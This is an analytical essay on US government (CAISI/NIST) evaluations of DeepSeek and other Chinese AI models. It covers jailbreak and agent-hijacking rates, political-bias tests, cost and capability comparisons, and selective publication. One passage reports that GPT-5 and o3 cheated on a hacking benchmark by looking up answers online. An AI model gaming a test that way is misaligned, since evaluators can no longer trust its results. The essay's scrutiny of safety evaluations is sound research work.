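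*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's answers followed the party line 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The gap is real, roughly twofold in English and at least fourfold in Chinese. But few people who read only "four times as many" would guess that 88% of DeepSeek's answers in Chinese did not repeat the party line.

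### Did CAISI treat the models alike?

CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own computers. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only through their developers' services or cloud companies, often with extra filters around the model.

That difference can produce a large gap by itself. Suppose two models each comply with 40% of harmful requests, and one developer adds a filter that stops 90% of the harmful answers. The filtered product will comply with 4%, so the unfiltered model will look ten times worse even though the two models are equally safe.

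CAISI explained its approach to this problem in a later report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from another Chinese company. It tested the American models' capabilities with their outer filters off, to measure the most they could do, and tested their security and safeguards with the filters on, as the public gets them. It ran the Chinese models without added filters in all tests, as a business that downloaded them might, and warned that tests through the Chinese developers' own services could give different results.

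Each choice is reasonable by itself, but together they mean that the American capability scores come from versions the public can't use, while the safety scores come from publicly available versions. If CAISI followed the same approach in 2025, its hijacking and jailbreaking figures compare products rather than the underlying models.

Comparing DeepSeek's models with gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, partly controls for the difference between open and closed models. In the full evaluation, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models helped with most of the harmful requests under jailbreaking, while the closed American models and gpt-oss did not. Filters therefore probably don't explain the whole jailbreaking gap. The hijacking result is less clear. CAISI found that gpt-oss "matched or exceeded" the robustness of the DeepSeek models, so it may have only tied with the best of them. The 12-fold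 figure leaves out gpt-oss, so much of that gap may come from the difference between open and closed models.

CAISI picked its American models from two companies that had testing agreements with it. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* points out that the evaluation left out Elon Musk's Grok. It also left out Google's and Meta's models. The selection was convenient, but two companies' models can't represent "American AI" on safeguards, which vary a great deal between developers.

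### Can outsiders repeat the tests?

Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the public benchmarks on DeepSeek's models, since the downloaded files stay the same. The American models' results are harder to reproduce because developers update and withdraw the models they host. Outsiders can't repeat the private benchmarks, which CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies.

Other agencies' involvement matters most for the political test. Reuters reported in *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, carried by The Standard, that State and Commerce Department officials had been quietly scoring Chinese models on how closely they followed the party line, using standard questions in Chinese and English. It isn't publicly known whether CAISI used any of their questions. Diplomats may know Chinese propaganda better than computer scientists do, but they also have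 a professional interest in exposing it.

Outside researchers have tested the same behaviour in other ways:

- *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to DeepSeek-R1 and several other models. R1's answers differed significantly from the rest, but those of a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Most of the comparison models were Western, and the researchers warn that others might have changed the result.
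- *InfoOps Bench* (2026) used 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of ordinary political requests but only 18% of these, the largest drop among 19 models. V4 Pro's rate fell by 55 percentage points.
- *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) scored three DeepSeek models and three American ones for political bias. The DeepSeek models had the three highest averages, but the lowest of them, at about 0.246, was barely above Claude Opus at 0.238.

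These studies make it very likely that CAISI found something real. They don't confirm its figure of four times, because they measured different things. A model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen, for example, is censoring but isn't repeating a false narrative. The Amazon result also shows why testers have to specify which copy of a model they used, since a finding about one copy may not hold for another.

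### Do the conclusions go beyond the data?

CAISI's own findings mostly stay close to its numbers, except on cost. NIST announced that "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", but the evidence compares one American model with one DeepSeek model. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. The comparison measured the cost of reaching similar performance, so the result depended on prices at the time and the tasks used.

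The claim about adoption is also weaker than it sounds. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% from January 2025, to about 11 times their earlier level, but the starting point was low because R1 only came out that month. A download also doesn't show that anyone used the model.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went much further in the same press release, concluding that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested only one foreign company's models, so its results are not evidence about French models, or about whether a Canadian hospital should rely on an American one. Lutnick also said that American AI "dominates" and that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". This fairly describes the jailbreaking result but exaggerates the performance results, where the widest gap was "over 20%".

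Eric Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* is the fullest attack on the evaluation, which he calls industrial policy presented as science. Hartford makes open models with their refusals removed, so he has a stake in the argument. He objects that CAISI used secret tests, looked for Chinese bias but not American bias, and left out older American models that might have been just as easy to jailbreak. He also stresses that CAISI produced no evidence of spyware or hidden backdoors, and that a model running on someone's own computer doesn't have to send any data to China.

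Hartford is wrong that CAISI made no comparison with other open models, since gpt-oss was one of the seven models it tested. NIST also didn't allege in its press release that DeepSeek's models contained spyware, so he is partly answering rumours that spread online after it came out. He may well be right that the safeguards are weak because DeepSeek spent less on safety training, but that gives a business no reason to disregard the weakness.

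His point about American bias is much better. A test made up of Communist Party narratives can only detect Chinese bias, so American models' low scores on it don't show that they are politically neutral. CAISI could defend the test as a measure of one foreign government's influence, which is what the Action Plan asked for. But it would then have to describe the result in those terms, not as a general finding that American models are more truthful.

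The best defence of the evaluation is that somebody deciding whether to install DeepSeek needed to know most of what CAISI found. For example, a company that lets an AI agent read its email should care whether a stranger's message can take control of the agent. If the result is accurate, the government's reason for running the test needn't matter to the company.

### The follow-up on DeepSeek V4 Pro

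On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of V4 Pro, DeepSeek's next major model, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gave each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and chose the values that best fitted the results, assuming that:

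Chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then converted abilities to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

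The size of the gap depends heavily on a few tests:

| Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Open to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% | Yes |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% | Yes |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% | Yes |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% | 78% | No |
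| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% | No |

V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model about two months older, on the science and mathematics tests, but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on the last three tests. Outsiders can't freely run two of those three, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on the third from a subset of the tasks. CAISI also gave each of its five subjects equal weight, so the single test of abstract reasoning counted for as much as three mathematics contests together.

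A critic could say that the American lead appears mainly where nobody can check it. CAISI could answer that developers training on the public tests, deliberately or not, would produce the same pattern, since only hidden questions would reveal the difference. That answer is plausible. CAISI also says that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, though readers could have verified this if it had published a dated list before testing. It reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes it unlikely that it set the model up badly.

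British tests provide a partial check, since they cover only hacking. On 70 hacking tasks, UK AISI found that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four to five months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*. On a simulated attack on a company network, UK AISI found that V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not the best model of its time at hacking. These results support a gap of several months but not an exact figure.

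The follow-up reversed the finding on cost. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met its conditions for similar ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Publishing this result is some evidence of independent judgement, because it undercut what NIST had announced in September and was unwelcome for a department that promotes American AI.

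The May evaluation had no security or political tests, so it could not show whether DeepSeek had fixed the most damaging problems. CAISI included V4 in the security tests for its July report on GLM-5.2, but by then it had replaced the public hijacking benchmark with a private one, so the hijacking scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. CAISI also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in December 2025, but it had expanded its political questions, so those scores aren't comparable with DeepSeek's. Better tests are welcome, but CAISI could have run some of the old ones alongside them to show whether the models were improving.

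### Which findings reach the public

Publishing only some measurements can mislead, even if every measurement is sound. Suppose a tester examines five American and five Chinese models and finds two serious flaws in each model. If it publishes only the Chinese results, the public will learn of ten flaws in Chinese models and none in American ones.

NIST's list of the centre's publications comes fairly close to this pattern. It shows no separate evaluation of an American model since late 2024, while reports on Chinese models continued even after the June 2026 instruction to stop publishing. NIST released the assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and CAISI, followed six days later. The list also has a later entry on GLM-5.3, another Chinese model. The June instruction was therefore not a complete ban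 on evaluations of named models, and in practice it seems to have mainly stopped CAISI from publishing on American ones.

The reports on Chinese models include American models for comparison. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI named the models it scored on building attacks against the software inside the Chrome browser. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the two institutes pooled the results of the leading American models without naming them in the text. Those models achieved the most serious kind of attack on an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

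The institutes described this result as Kimi K3 performing "significantly below" the leaders. But a high score on a hacking test also means a model could be more dangerous, and the American models were the more capable attackers in these tests. Their developers reduce the danger by adding safeguards and keeping the weights private. A separate report could have examined how well those safeguards worked, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2.

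CAISI has published some unflattering facts about American models. NIST reported that GPT-5 cheated on a hacking benchmark three times, and o3 once, by finding the answers online, while DeepSeek's models did not. The GLM-5.2 report was also more favorable to the model than propaganda would have been. CAISI said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and none of the 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it.

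The measurements in the DeepSeek evaluation seem broadly sound, though there are real doubts about the hijacking ratio and the general claim about cost. The decision to make and publish them clearly served the sponsor. The president's plan ordered the work, and a secretary who promotes American AI used the results to do so. The plan told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models but, as NIST describes it, only to assess American ones, so the public gets a lopsided picture even if every number is accurate.

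Readers can answer some of the remaining questions from the full technical report, but others depend on records that only the government or the developers hold.

| Question | Answer for the DeepSeek evaluation | What would settle the unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Did CAISI treat the models alike? | Partly; it ran DeepSeek's models without added filters | The settings and filters used for each of the seven models |
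| Can outsiders repeat the tests? | The public ones, yes; the private ones, no | The private questions, shown to an outside reviewer |
| Do the claims fit the data? | CAISI's mostly do; Lutnick's do not | The full report, for the rates behind each ratio |
| Did comparable American findings appear? | Scores for comparison, but no separate report | A list of every model CAISI has tested |
| Legal status | No statute of its own | Already known |
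| Secure leadership | No protection from dismissal | Already known |
| Free choice of subject | No; the Action Plan chose Chinese models | Instructions on which models to compare |
| Access to information | Full for DeepSeek's weights; by consent for closed American models | The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Content and timing | Unknown | Drafts, and a record of who approved the release |
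| Follow-up | Partial, with changed tests | Results of the 2025 tests on V4 Pro |
| Resources | Small, and controlled by the department | The budget and staff hours for this evaluation |
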